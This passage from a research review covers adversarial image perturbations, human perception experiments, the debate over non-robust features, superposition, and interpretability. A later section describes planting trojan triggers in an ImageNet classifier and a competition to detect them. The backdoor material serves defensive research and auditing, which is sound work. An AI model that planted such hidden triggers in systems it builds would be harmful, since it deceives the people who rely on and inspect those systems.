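where p is the rate with full attention. For the circles and triangles p should be 1, which gives γ, and the researchers could then solve for p on the other pictures. The average γ was only 4.9%, so the correction changed little.

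When the untargeted change came from the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. Changes from the standard network had very little effect. In a follow-up with a budget of 20, the robust network's changes disrupted people's answers about as often when people saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds as when they saw them more briefly, so the short viewing time doesn't explain the result.

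The targeted changes made people more likely to pick the chosen class. At a budget of 30, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The rate for unaltered images would be even lower, because people misclassified those only 11.6% of the time, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong answers. Targeted changes from the standard network had no effect.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, and this didn't work either. If the two photographs are 130 apart, a change of 30 goes less than a quarter of the way from one to the other, so a dog blended with a crab still looks clearly like a dog, with a faint crab over it. Blending needed a budget of 47 to get people to report the target class more than 10% of the time, while the search needed about 9 with the network trained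 at 3 and 11 with the one trained at 10.

A change with a small L2 length can still be visible. Changing every value in a square patch 58 pixels wide, about 7% of the picture, by 0.3 reaches a limit of 30. The altered pictures visibly take on features of the new animal, and people stop reporting the old one at a surprisingly short distance.

The method also worked for classes outside the original nine, such as koala, octopus and zebra, though less well on average. For these, the search moved the network's internal features towards their average over 60 photographs of the class. Given two targets at once, such as frog and bird, the search often combined features of both in ways people could recognise, and not just by putting them in different parts of the picture. Three targets were usually too many for a budget of 30.

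### Why noise gave the highest score

Most of these searches started from photographs in the dataset. The researchers repeated them with other start images, at the same budget of 30:

| Start image | Reports of the target class |
| --- | --- |
| Photographs from the dataset | 60% |
| Photographs of the same kinds of animal from elsewhere | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs | 55% |
| Uniform random noise | 70% |

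The rates for the three kinds of photograph are similar, so the effect doesn't depend on pictures like those used in training. The figure for noise is odd, because Gaziv and colleagues also report that searches from noise often failed to produce convincing pictures of some targets.

The likely explanation is that noise contains no animal, whereas a photograph of a dog gives people a good reason to answer "dog", which the change has to overcome. There was also no "nothing" button, so a slight hint in the noise could decide the answer. A greenish blur may be a poor picture of a frog and still fit "frog" better than the other eight labels.

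Random guessing adds little to the 70%. If people recognised the target in some pictures and picked one of the nine buttons at random for the rest, they would have to recognise it in 66% of the pictures to score 70%. But if they could narrow the rest down to two plausible animals and guess between them, recognising it in 40% would be enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, but adding a "nothing" button or letting people name what they saw in their own words could.

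The budget also matters because an image of uniform noise is about 112 from mid-grey, so a change of 30 can't remove most of the static. People can make out broad shapes through static more easily than fine detail, so a picture would be suggestive but not convincing. The 60% from photographs is therefore better evidence that the network and people share features of the target, because those participants could have chosen the original animal instead.

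### Brief glimpses and tiny changes

Image changes found using standard networks can influence people too, but only slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once. They first blurred each network's input increasingly towards the edges, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels.

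Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes when the change favoured the wrong label. To test whether the change had simply spoiled the picture, the researchers also flipped the same changes upside down before adding them, and the flipped changes caused fewer mistakes.

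In a stricter test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an airplane that the search had changed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes tested (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage). Damage to the picture can't easily explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong label over the other.

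Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original class. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this with cats and dogs in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). The error rate was 13.5% with the changes the right way up and 8.9% with them upside down. The researchers acknowledge that changes this large may simply hide parts of the animal.

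The main experiments used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and set no time limit. People saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and said which looked more like a given class. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People's choices depended on which of the two classes the question named, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

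Even with changes of two brightness levels, people's choices matched the search's target 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. This effect is tiny but statistically solid, with 389 participants. A network that had played no part in the search matched the target 85.3% of the time. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors even at 16 levels. The changes shift people's judgement slightly in the expected direction but rarely change how they classify a picture.

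These results are compatible with the standard network's failure in the animal experiment, because a nine-way choice about a picture that clearly shows a dog would probably not reveal an effect this small. When people directly compared changes from two standard networks, they chose those from a network similar to a vision transformer more often than those from a convolutional one. The preferred changes tended to contain more edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16).

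### Faces and monkey neurons

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, turned human faces into monkey faces, monkey faces into human faces, and noise into human faces. They recorded how face-selective neurons in two monkeys responded to the altered images, and trained a separate classifier to predict the category from this activity. They also asked people online to classify the images, each shown for at least a second. The largest changes had a root mean square of about 28 brightness levels per pixel value.

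The researchers compared several ways of changing the pictures, including an attack on 14 ordinary networks at once and blending with the most similar face in the target category. They also ran searches on a model of the monkey's neurons, made from an ordinary network and an extra layer fitted to the responses of 22 neurons. The table gives the best success rate at the largest change.

| Change | People | Monkey neurons |
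| --- | --- | --- |
| Human face to monkey face | 64% (neuron model) | 21% (an image-translation network) |
| Monkey face to human face | 77% (blending) | Unclear, since blurring and other damage also worked |
| Noise to human face | 94% (blending) | 91% (blending) |

The attack on the 14 networks mostly failed. Blending worked much better than it had with animals, probably because all faces have a similar layout and the researchers chose the closest of 250 faces.

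People mostly ignored changes that raised the standard networks' class scores. But when human faces were changed so that the neuron model's predicted neural activity resembled the response to monkey faces, people's reports often changed to match. The network inside the neuron model had no adversarial training, so standard networks compute some features that can change what people report, even if a search on the class score doesn't find them.

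Noise was again a special case. People reported faces in about 60% of the noise pictures at the smallest change tested, with the best methods. Yuan and colleagues point out that people readily see faces in random patterns and that the instructions had told participants to look for them. The changes needed for a 50% success rate, again as root mean squares, show how much the start image matters:

| Change | People | Ordinary networks |
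| --- | --- | --- |
| Human face to monkey face | 27 brightness levels | 1.4 |
| Noise to human face | 8 (extrapolated) | 73 |

People's answers were much harder to change than the networks' when the picture started as a face, but much easier when it started as noise. The comparison from noise is uneven because people only had to choose between "face" and "not a face", while the networks had to score the human face above 1,000 other classes. The network tests also used noise with mostly coarse patterns, which seemed especially hard for a search to turn into a face.

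Later work achieved more precise control of neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of visual processing in the monkey brain. Overnight, they fitted a network to predict the responses and searched for changes to new photographs that would raise activity at one site without changing it at the others. The next day, they showed the monkeys the altered photographs.

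In one set of seven sites, activity at three targeted sites rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. These increases exceeded the full range of responses to 50 unaltered photographs, and the other sites changed little. The researchers could barely see the changes to the photographs. Each photograph needed its own change, because the network predicted that adding the same change to every photograph would have no consistent effect. The network also overestimated how strongly the neurons would respond. The experiment measured neural activity but didn't test what the monkeys saw, so it can't show that these photographs had crossed a category boundary.

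### Using the search to teach people

A search can also make the correct class easier for people to recognise. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) changed photographs of 16 kinds of animal to raise an adversarially trained ResNet50's score for the correct label. When people saw each picture for 17 milliseconds, their accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on pictures changed with an L2 budget of 20. Three ordinary enhancement tools, which adjust qualities such as contrast and colour, had no significant effect even though they changed the pictures more.

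The researchers then taught beginners to identify moth species, skin lesions and abnormal colon tissue. They started with photographs that the network scored as easy, and altered them within an L2 budget of 8 to make their features more distinct. After each block of trials they halved the budget, until it reached zero, while the photographs became harder. The final test used randomly chosen, unaltered photographs.

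With four moth species to choose from, average test accuracy was 60%, compared with 47% for people who had ordinary lessons. For four kinds of skin lesion, the averages were 47% and 38%. Accuracy also improved on the tissue samples, and training took 20% to 23% less time across the three tasks. Enhancing the pictures without selecting easy ones raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions.

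In these experiments, participants used what they had learned to classify pictures that no search had changed, so at least some of the features the network strengthened must be real and useful, which the altered animals couldn't show. One visible example is the wing spot of a moth species, which the search enlarged. The changes may also help by removing distractions, as in a photograph of an antelope where the search blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind it.

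Talbot and colleagues warn that the search can make a class look too uniform. Strongly enhanced harmless moles all tended to become smooth, regular blobs. This helps distinguish them from melanoma, which is often irregular, but hides how much real moles vary.

### When an attacked image no longer fits its label

Even an attack limited to small pixel changes can change what people see in an image. If a network then stops giving the original label, its robust accuracy falls, even though its new answer may be more sensible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how often this happens on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

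Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then classified those 2,629 images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced what looked like a different class. The others showed nothing clear.

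Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. The researchers estimated that the average person would get 90.46% of all the attacked images right, assuming that people agree with the original label whenever the network does. A classifier would therefore have to disagree with people on about a tenth of the images to score 100%. The researchers separately predicted from many training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with larger networks and more data.

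The human results are rough because they come from only three people, all from the research team. The team also checked only the images that the network got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise the network's score. Some of the other 7,371 images may have stopped looking like their original class to people. The attack targeted the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness. An attack designed for people would presumably lower their accuracy further.

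Robust accuracy is still useful for comparing networks, but 100% is the wrong goal when the attack can change what an image shows. The problem may grow as networks improve, because an attack on a robust network more often has to add features of another class.

### How much of the gap remains

Small changes in certain directions can also change which category people see in an ordinary photograph. Researchers had missed this because random changes are rarely in those directions, and most changes computed with standard networks aren't either. Part of the supposed gap between people and classifiers therefore came from testing people with the wrong changes.

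The remaining gap is substantial. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did to show the same level of disruption. For a fair comparison, they used a second network with the same design and type of training as the one that had guided the search, but different random starting parameters. This second network still had far more in common with the first than a person does, which may account for some of the difference.

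The factor of two also doesn't mean that human boundaries are twice as far away. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so the search had to use a network as an imperfect guide. With a better guide, the search might find smaller changes that work on people. The researchers don't know whether every photograph has such a change nearby, whether every class can be reached, or how much the effective changes differ from person to person. They tested only ResNet50 networks and mostly L2 budgets, and they don't claim that people become robust through anything like adversarial training.

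Reznik and colleagues found much larger disagreements by looking for them directly. They took four strong adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for images that two of them labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Each search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, so the results contained object-like shapes instead of static. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 images.

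The classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so each person's answer matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. Agreement was no better on images that all ten viewers labelled the same way.

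The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images, so nothing forced their average to 50%. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

This is compatible with the results on altered animals, because the generated images could be far from the photographs around which adversarial training constrains a classifier. The two searches also had different goals. The search on a single robust network often found changes that affected people's classifications in the same way, but the network and people could still disagree on other images. Reznik and colleagues searched for images on which two classifiers disagreed, so at least one classifier had to differ from people on every image.

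## Do unrecognisable perturbations carry real class information?

A targeted search can alter noise until a standard classifier confidently labels it "ostrich", even though people see no ostrich in it. The search may have exploited an accident of that one network's parameters, or it may have added a pattern that real photographs of ostriches contain but people can't see. People can't tell us which, since they would see no ostrich in either case. To find out, researchers have trained new networks on such patterns and tested whether these networks learn anything about real photographs.

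### Training on photographs with the wrong labels

The best-known experiment is by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over real images x and their labels y is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can bring that average down to zero or below with small pixel changes. To test whether classifiers learn such features, the researchers followed these steps:

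1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
3. Run a targeted search of 100 steps on the network, within a small L2 budget.
4. Replace the photograph's label with the target.
5. Train a new network from scratch on only the altered photographs and their new labels, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The perturbation budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. If spread evenly, either budget would change each pixel value by about two brightness levels. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

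In one version, the researchers gave each photograph a random target. In the other, the target was the class after the photograph's true class in the list, so every bird was assigned "cat" and every cat "deer".

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
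| Altered photographs, systematic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either dataset, so the new networks learned a lot about real photographs from labels that look wrong to people.

The systematic version is the harder test because the visible content of the training photographs perfectly predicts their labels, whereas it hardly helps when targets are random and the photographs labelled "cat" show all kinds of things. A network that relies on visible content in the systematic version will learn to call birds "cat" and will misclassify nearly every ordinary test photograph. To reach 43.7% accuracy on those photographs, the network must often have relied on the faint patterns instead. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels, its predictions matched only 16.2% of them.

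A control experiment used an adversarially trained network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations, to make the CIFAR-10 perturbations. The new network's test accuracy fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with systematic ones. In the systematic version, its predictions matched 65.5% of the shifted labels. The original result therefore depends on patterns that the standard network responds to.

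These patterns also help explain why adversarial examples often fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the systematic dataset, and ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that learned most from that dataset. Networks trained on similar data probably learn many of the same non-robust features.

### How a useful signal can escape notice

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which each class follows a normal distribution. When the features vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and B alone 98%. The best classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight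 of 0.1/0.0025 = 40.

A typical image of the second class has a score of −1 − 4 = −5. A search that follows the gradient reaches the decision boundary by raising B by 0.125 and A by only 0.003. If A is the outline of a wing and B is a faint texture, nobody will see a wing in the result, even though the search has mainly changed B, the more reliable feature.

In their solution, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the features varied more than they do. This reduces B's weight much more than A's, so a search then has to change A visibly.

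### Perturbations placed on noise

Each perturbation in these experiments was still added to a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise. They changed each noise image until its features in the standard network's second-to-last layer resembled those of a training photograph, then gave it that photograph's label. The results did not look like the photographs. A new network trained on them classified 45.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 87.7% when the searches had started from other photographs. A network can therefore learn something about real classes from images that look like static, though here the search had tried to match a real photograph's whole list of features rather than just a label.

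Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ordinary label-based perturbations on noise. Their theory covers networks with two layers of weights, of which only the first is trained, and two classes labelled +1 and −1. It assumes that the training images are nearly at right angles to each other, so multiplying two of them value by value and adding the results gives nearly zero. After long training, the label of an image z then depends only on the sign of

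f(z) = Σ λₙyₙ(xₙ · z)

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ its label and λₙ a positive weight. The gradient of f with respect to z is

w = Σ λₙyₙxₙ

The vector w is the sum of all the training images, with those of one class added and those of the other subtracted. A perturbation of length ε towards target t is εtw/‖w‖, so every training image contributes to it.

Now suppose a new network trains on noise images Xₙ with these perturbations added, each labelled with its random target tₙ. Its decision rule is again a sum of its training images multiplied by their labels. Since tₙ² = 1, each image contributes

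tₙXₙ + εw/‖w‖

apart from its weight. The noise terms point in random directions and largely cancel out, while the perturbations all point in the same direction and add up. With enough examples and enough pixels, the new network gives nearly the same labels as the first, even though it has never seen a natural image.

In an artificial test, Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to noise images with 10,000 values each. The perturbations were about 1.4% as long as the noise. A network trained on 10,000 of these images classified the original data with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% for noise without perturbations. But the original data were also random noise with random labels, and the first network had trained on the same images used in the test. The classes had no real features to learn, so the perturbations only passed on what the first network had memorised. Retraining is therefore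 evidence of real class information only if the test images are new to both networks.

The researchers also tested real datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images for L2 perturbations with random targets.

| Dataset | Perturbations on the dataset's own images | Perturbations on noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 92.9% | 27.9% |
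| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 10.2% |

Networks trained on perturbed noise learned something about digits and clothes but nothing about CIFAR-10 photographs, where chance accuracy is 10%. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for the new network to learn features that work on both. The 45.6% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues got from noise suggests that the failure is specific to this setup, which used small perturbations and only 100 search steps instead of 10,000.

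Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), later dropped the right-angle assumption by considering very wide networks. Their proof also covers training on the perturbations alone. Each perturbation is still roughly a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on images similar to the starting image. The researchers acknowledge that this theory only covers low-level features, while deep networks also compute higher-level ones. The theory also doesn't explain why perturbations from deep networks look like static, since a sum of photographs would look more like a blur.

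In the first theory, the perturbation for a given target is the same for every image. A rough equivalent in real networks is the universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on many different images. Jetley, Lord and Torr found that networks need some of the patterns that can cause misclassification to classify ordinary images, even though these patterns look meaningless to people. Ilyas and colleagues consider them further examples of non-robust features.

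### Could the information have leaked in another way?

A small perturbation can also contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature averages zero before the attack, both among images labelled "cat" and among those labelled "dog". After the attack the averages are +0.1 and −0.1, so a network could learn to tell the two labels apart using a robust, visible feature.

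Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. Using only these features, a linear classifier trained on the random-target CIFAR-10 data correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs. This is a lower bound on the leakage, because more complex robust features could add to it. On the systematic data, the same method gave 6.81%, below chance, as expected when visible features point to the wrong label. Robust features may account for a fair part of the 63.3% accuracy in the random version, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7% accuracy in the systematic one.

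Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment works without perturbations. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs, with the first network's wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. He also trained a network only on pictures of clothing, each labelled with the digit an earlier network had predicted for it. This network classified handwritten digits with 91% accuracy. In his view, the labels carry information about the first network, so the new one partly copies it.

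In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that this kind of copying is what they had proposed. If a network labels a photograph of a horse on grass as "frog" because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, another network can learn that association from the mistake. The association will help the second network classify new photographs only if frogs really do tend to appear against green backgrounds.

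Wallace's experiments show that success in retraining needn't come from hidden patterns in the pixels. But his labels came from the first network's predictions. In the systematic version of the original experiment, the labels followed a fixed rule and contained no information about the first network, so anything the new network learned from the first must have come through the pixel changes.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

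Some perturbations fool a network without containing useful class information. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs such perturbations for a CIFAR-10 network. Each step of the search raises the target's probability on that network and the original label's probability on ten others. The search therefore avoids patterns that would also raise the target's probability on the other networks.

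Nakkiran then repeated the systematic relabelling experiment with these perturbations. In the table, "transfer" is how often a newly trained network classifies the altered images as the target class. The last two columns show the retrained network's scores on ordinary photographs.

| Search and budget | Transfer | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
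| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

All four searches succeeded on the attacked network at least 98.6% of the time, so its response doesn't show which perturbations contain useful information. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the retrained network simply learned to associate the visible content with the wrong label. Even with the ordinary L-infinity search, the retrained network relied more on the visible content than on the perturbations, so the preference for non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found depends on the attack.

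Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contain no fragile pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. But changes of 0.01 could fool a ResNet18 on almost every test image once it had been trained long enough to fit nearly all of the wrong labels. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

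Engstrom and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can be bugs in this sense. They say they claimed only that some come from useful features, so removing the bugs would not remove the problem. The two sides disagree less than you would expect from their papers' titles. Nakkiran also concludes that the ordinary search finds features, although bugs are abundant too.

The results suggest that a fooling image is more likely to contain real class information if other networks give it the same label, though the networks could all be making the same mistake.

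### Are these features useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than predicting labels. They made two artificial versions of each dataset by the feature-matching method, one with an adversarially trained network and one with a standard network. They then trained networks on each version in four ways:

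- predicting labels
- matching differently altered copies of the same image
- filling in hidden parts of an image
- removing noise with a diffusion model

Li and colleagues scored each network by training a linear classifier on its internal features and dividing the accuracy by what the same kind of training achieved on the original images. A feature's overall score is its worst result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust features worked much better for predicting labels than for the other three tasks, so the researchers call them shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

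This is good evidence that the patterns are narrow, and it fits the impression that they leave out most of what an image shows. But it doesn't contradict the relabelling results, because a pattern can reliably predict "cat" and still be no help in filling in a missing ear. Also, when the training images are mostly static, much of what the network learns is how to reconstruct static. Li and colleagues define "truly useful" more strictly than Ilyas and colleagues did, so non-robust features can meet the earlier definition but not the stricter one.

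Li and colleagues also question the theory's claim about robust features. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features gives a fairly robust classifier. Li and colleagues found little robustness when they used stronger attacks and other training methods, so the robustness of a feature may depend on how a network learns it.

The division into robust and non-robust features may be too simple. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued in 2021 that networks may entangle the two. Goh described one way this could happen, where a feature combines a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile part. The whole feature would count as useful and non-robust, even though an attack would change only the useless part. The systematic experiment is evidence against this as the main explanation. If the attack had changed only useless parts, the new network would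 have linked the useful parts to the wrong labels and failed the ordinary test.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation is superposition, the overlap between the directions in which a network stores its features. Only a few features are active at once on ordinary images, so this overlap usually causes little interference.

A search can find a perturbation that combines many features unrelated to the target class into a strong signal for that class. Suppose 50 features unrelated to ostriches each overlap with the network's "ostrich" direction by 0.1. Activating each one at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the ostrich signal, as much as a real ostrich feature at full strength. Each of the 50 features may be too faint to see, and together they may not look like anything recognisable.

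*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this idea in small networks whose layers have fewer dimensions than features, so the features overlap. Attacks used this overlap, called superposition, to strengthen the target class and weaken the original one at the same time. Correlations in the data affected how the networks arranged their features, which could explain why an attack on one network works on another. The paper concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

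Gorton and Lewis propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), when perturbations can be up to a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms. An estimate of the number of features per dimension also has a correlation of about 0.99 with vulnerability, and it falls with adversarial training. These are strong associations, but the review cautions that the formula for the attack doesn't by itself establish superposition as the cause.

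Superposition makes it harder to separate features from bugs. The 50 features may all be real, but they aren't features of ostriches, and the confident label comes from how the network stores them. Superposition explains unrecognisable patterns well, but the relabelling experiment less directly. A pattern that works only through interference needn't occur in real photographs of ostriches, so it isn't obvious why training on it would help a network recognise real ostriches. The new network may arrange its features in a similar way, or ordinary searches may use both interference and real features of the target.

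### Unrecognisable does not mean meaningless

The systematic relabelling experiment is the best evidence that a classifier can learn something true about photographs that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, draws the same conclusion and suggests that people's eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that they may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues mention a related finding by Hendrycks and Gilmer, whose networks learned to classify photographs from only their finest detail.

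Whether people recognise the target in a picture is therefore a separate question from whether the picture contains information about it. Human experiments can answer the first question, but the second requires a test on new photographs. People don't recognise the target in either Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations or Nakkiran's, but a network learned about the target only from Ilyas and colleagues' perturbations.

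Ilyas and colleagues warn that searching with image priors can hide features that the classifier uses. A clear picture of an ostrich produced this way may therefore leave out some of the most predictive features the classifier has learned about ostriches.

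## Do the images reveal features known to be there?

The best-known case of a targeted search seeming to expose a classifier's mistake comes from Google. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of classes such as "banana" from random noise, using an image prior that kept neighbouring pixels similar. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached.

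They inferred that the network hadn't separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it. The prior can't produce an arm, so the arm very likely came from the network. But the network could have learned to use the arm in several ways. An arm might only add a little to the score, in which case the network would still recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor. If an arm were necessary, the network would miss that dumbbell. If an arm were sufficient, it would classify photographs of people waving as dumbbells.

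One could settle whether the network uses arms to recognize dumbbells by testing it on ordinary photographs of dumbbells without arms and arms without dumbbells, or by erasing the arm from a photograph and measuring how far the dumbbell score falls. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that maybe the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm, but they reported no test of this. One could check by looking through the training photographs.

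### Planting features and looking for them

Another approach is to plant a feature in a network and see whether the pictures reveal it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 false associations, called trojans, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan makes the network report a particular wrong class when a trigger is present. They did this by training the network for two more passes through the data with a small share of the photographs altered or relabelled, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

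| Kind of trigger (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji gives "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| A real object in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The researchers then compared nine methods of synthesising images, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each method made 100 pictures per trigger, and they kept the ten with the best loss. For each method, 100 people looked at these pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

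The best single method helped people find the right trigger 49% of the time. Allowing for guesses, people probably recognised no more than about 42% of the triggers. No single method was generally successful with the textures. Showing people all the pictures together gave the best results, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

As with ordinary classes, the results depended heavily on how the search represented the picture. Searches on the target's class score using Olah and colleagues' Fourier parameterisation gave no convincing sign of success. When the researchers instead used a pattern-generating network to draw the picture, the search was among the better methods, although it used the same class score in the same ResNet50.

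A search can miss a planted feature because the real features of the class score higher. Suppose that filling the picture with insect parts adds 5 to the "cicada" score and filling it with forks adds 3. If a share a of the picture shows insect parts and the rest shows forks, the score is

5a + 3(1 − a)

which is highest when a = 1. The best picture contains no forks, yet adding a fork to an ordinary photograph would still raise the score. Tagade and Rumbelow ran into this problem in a later competition. They found that maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features behind the stronger ones from ordinary training, and changing their objective only partly helped.

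Casper and colleagues point out that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. The test also has only 12 triggers, and people chose from a list instead of naming what they saw.

### Four secret triggers

The researchers had also planted four secret triggers and invited others to find them. The rules on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page allowed any method but only one guess per trigger. This test was harder than the eight-way choice because there was no list of options. The answers were a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

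Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that two of the five entrants found all four triggers, two found three and one found only the spoon. Yun's team, which found all four, also beat the 49% record on the original 12 triggers. The team trained an image generator to make patches that cause the target label without looking like the target, which avoids the problem of getting images of cicadas, the target, when looking for a fork, the trigger.

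The other perfect score came from *TextCAVs* (2024), which tests words instead of synthesising images. It uses CLIP's text embeddings to translate a word such as "carrot" into a direction among the network's internal features, then calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the class score. Testing thousands of words this way takes little compute. So synthesised images can reveal a planted object, but other methods can too, and may be easier.

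Both of the successful methods also compared the altered network with an unaltered one. *TextCAVs* looked for words that affected only the altered network, and Yun's team looked for differences between the two networks' predictions. Someone inspecting a classifier for unknown flaws has no version without them to compare it with, so these scores probably overstate how well the methods would do in practice.

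For "punching bag", one entrant guessed boxing gloves instead of the potted plant. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so the network may well have learned that association from ordinary photographs. The organisers have to count this guess as a mistake because they only know about the features they planted. No method revealed the textures reliably, so nearly all the successes were with patches and objects.

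### Pasting a real object into a photograph

Researchers can still test what a picture suggests if the feature wasn't planted. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched for patches that would make a ResNet50 label bees as flies. Each patch covered a sixteenth of the photograph and had to work in random positions on many photographs of bees. Adjusting the pixels directly produced a fine pattern with no clear objects, while adjusting the internal values of the image generator BigGAN produced a patch with coloured circles.

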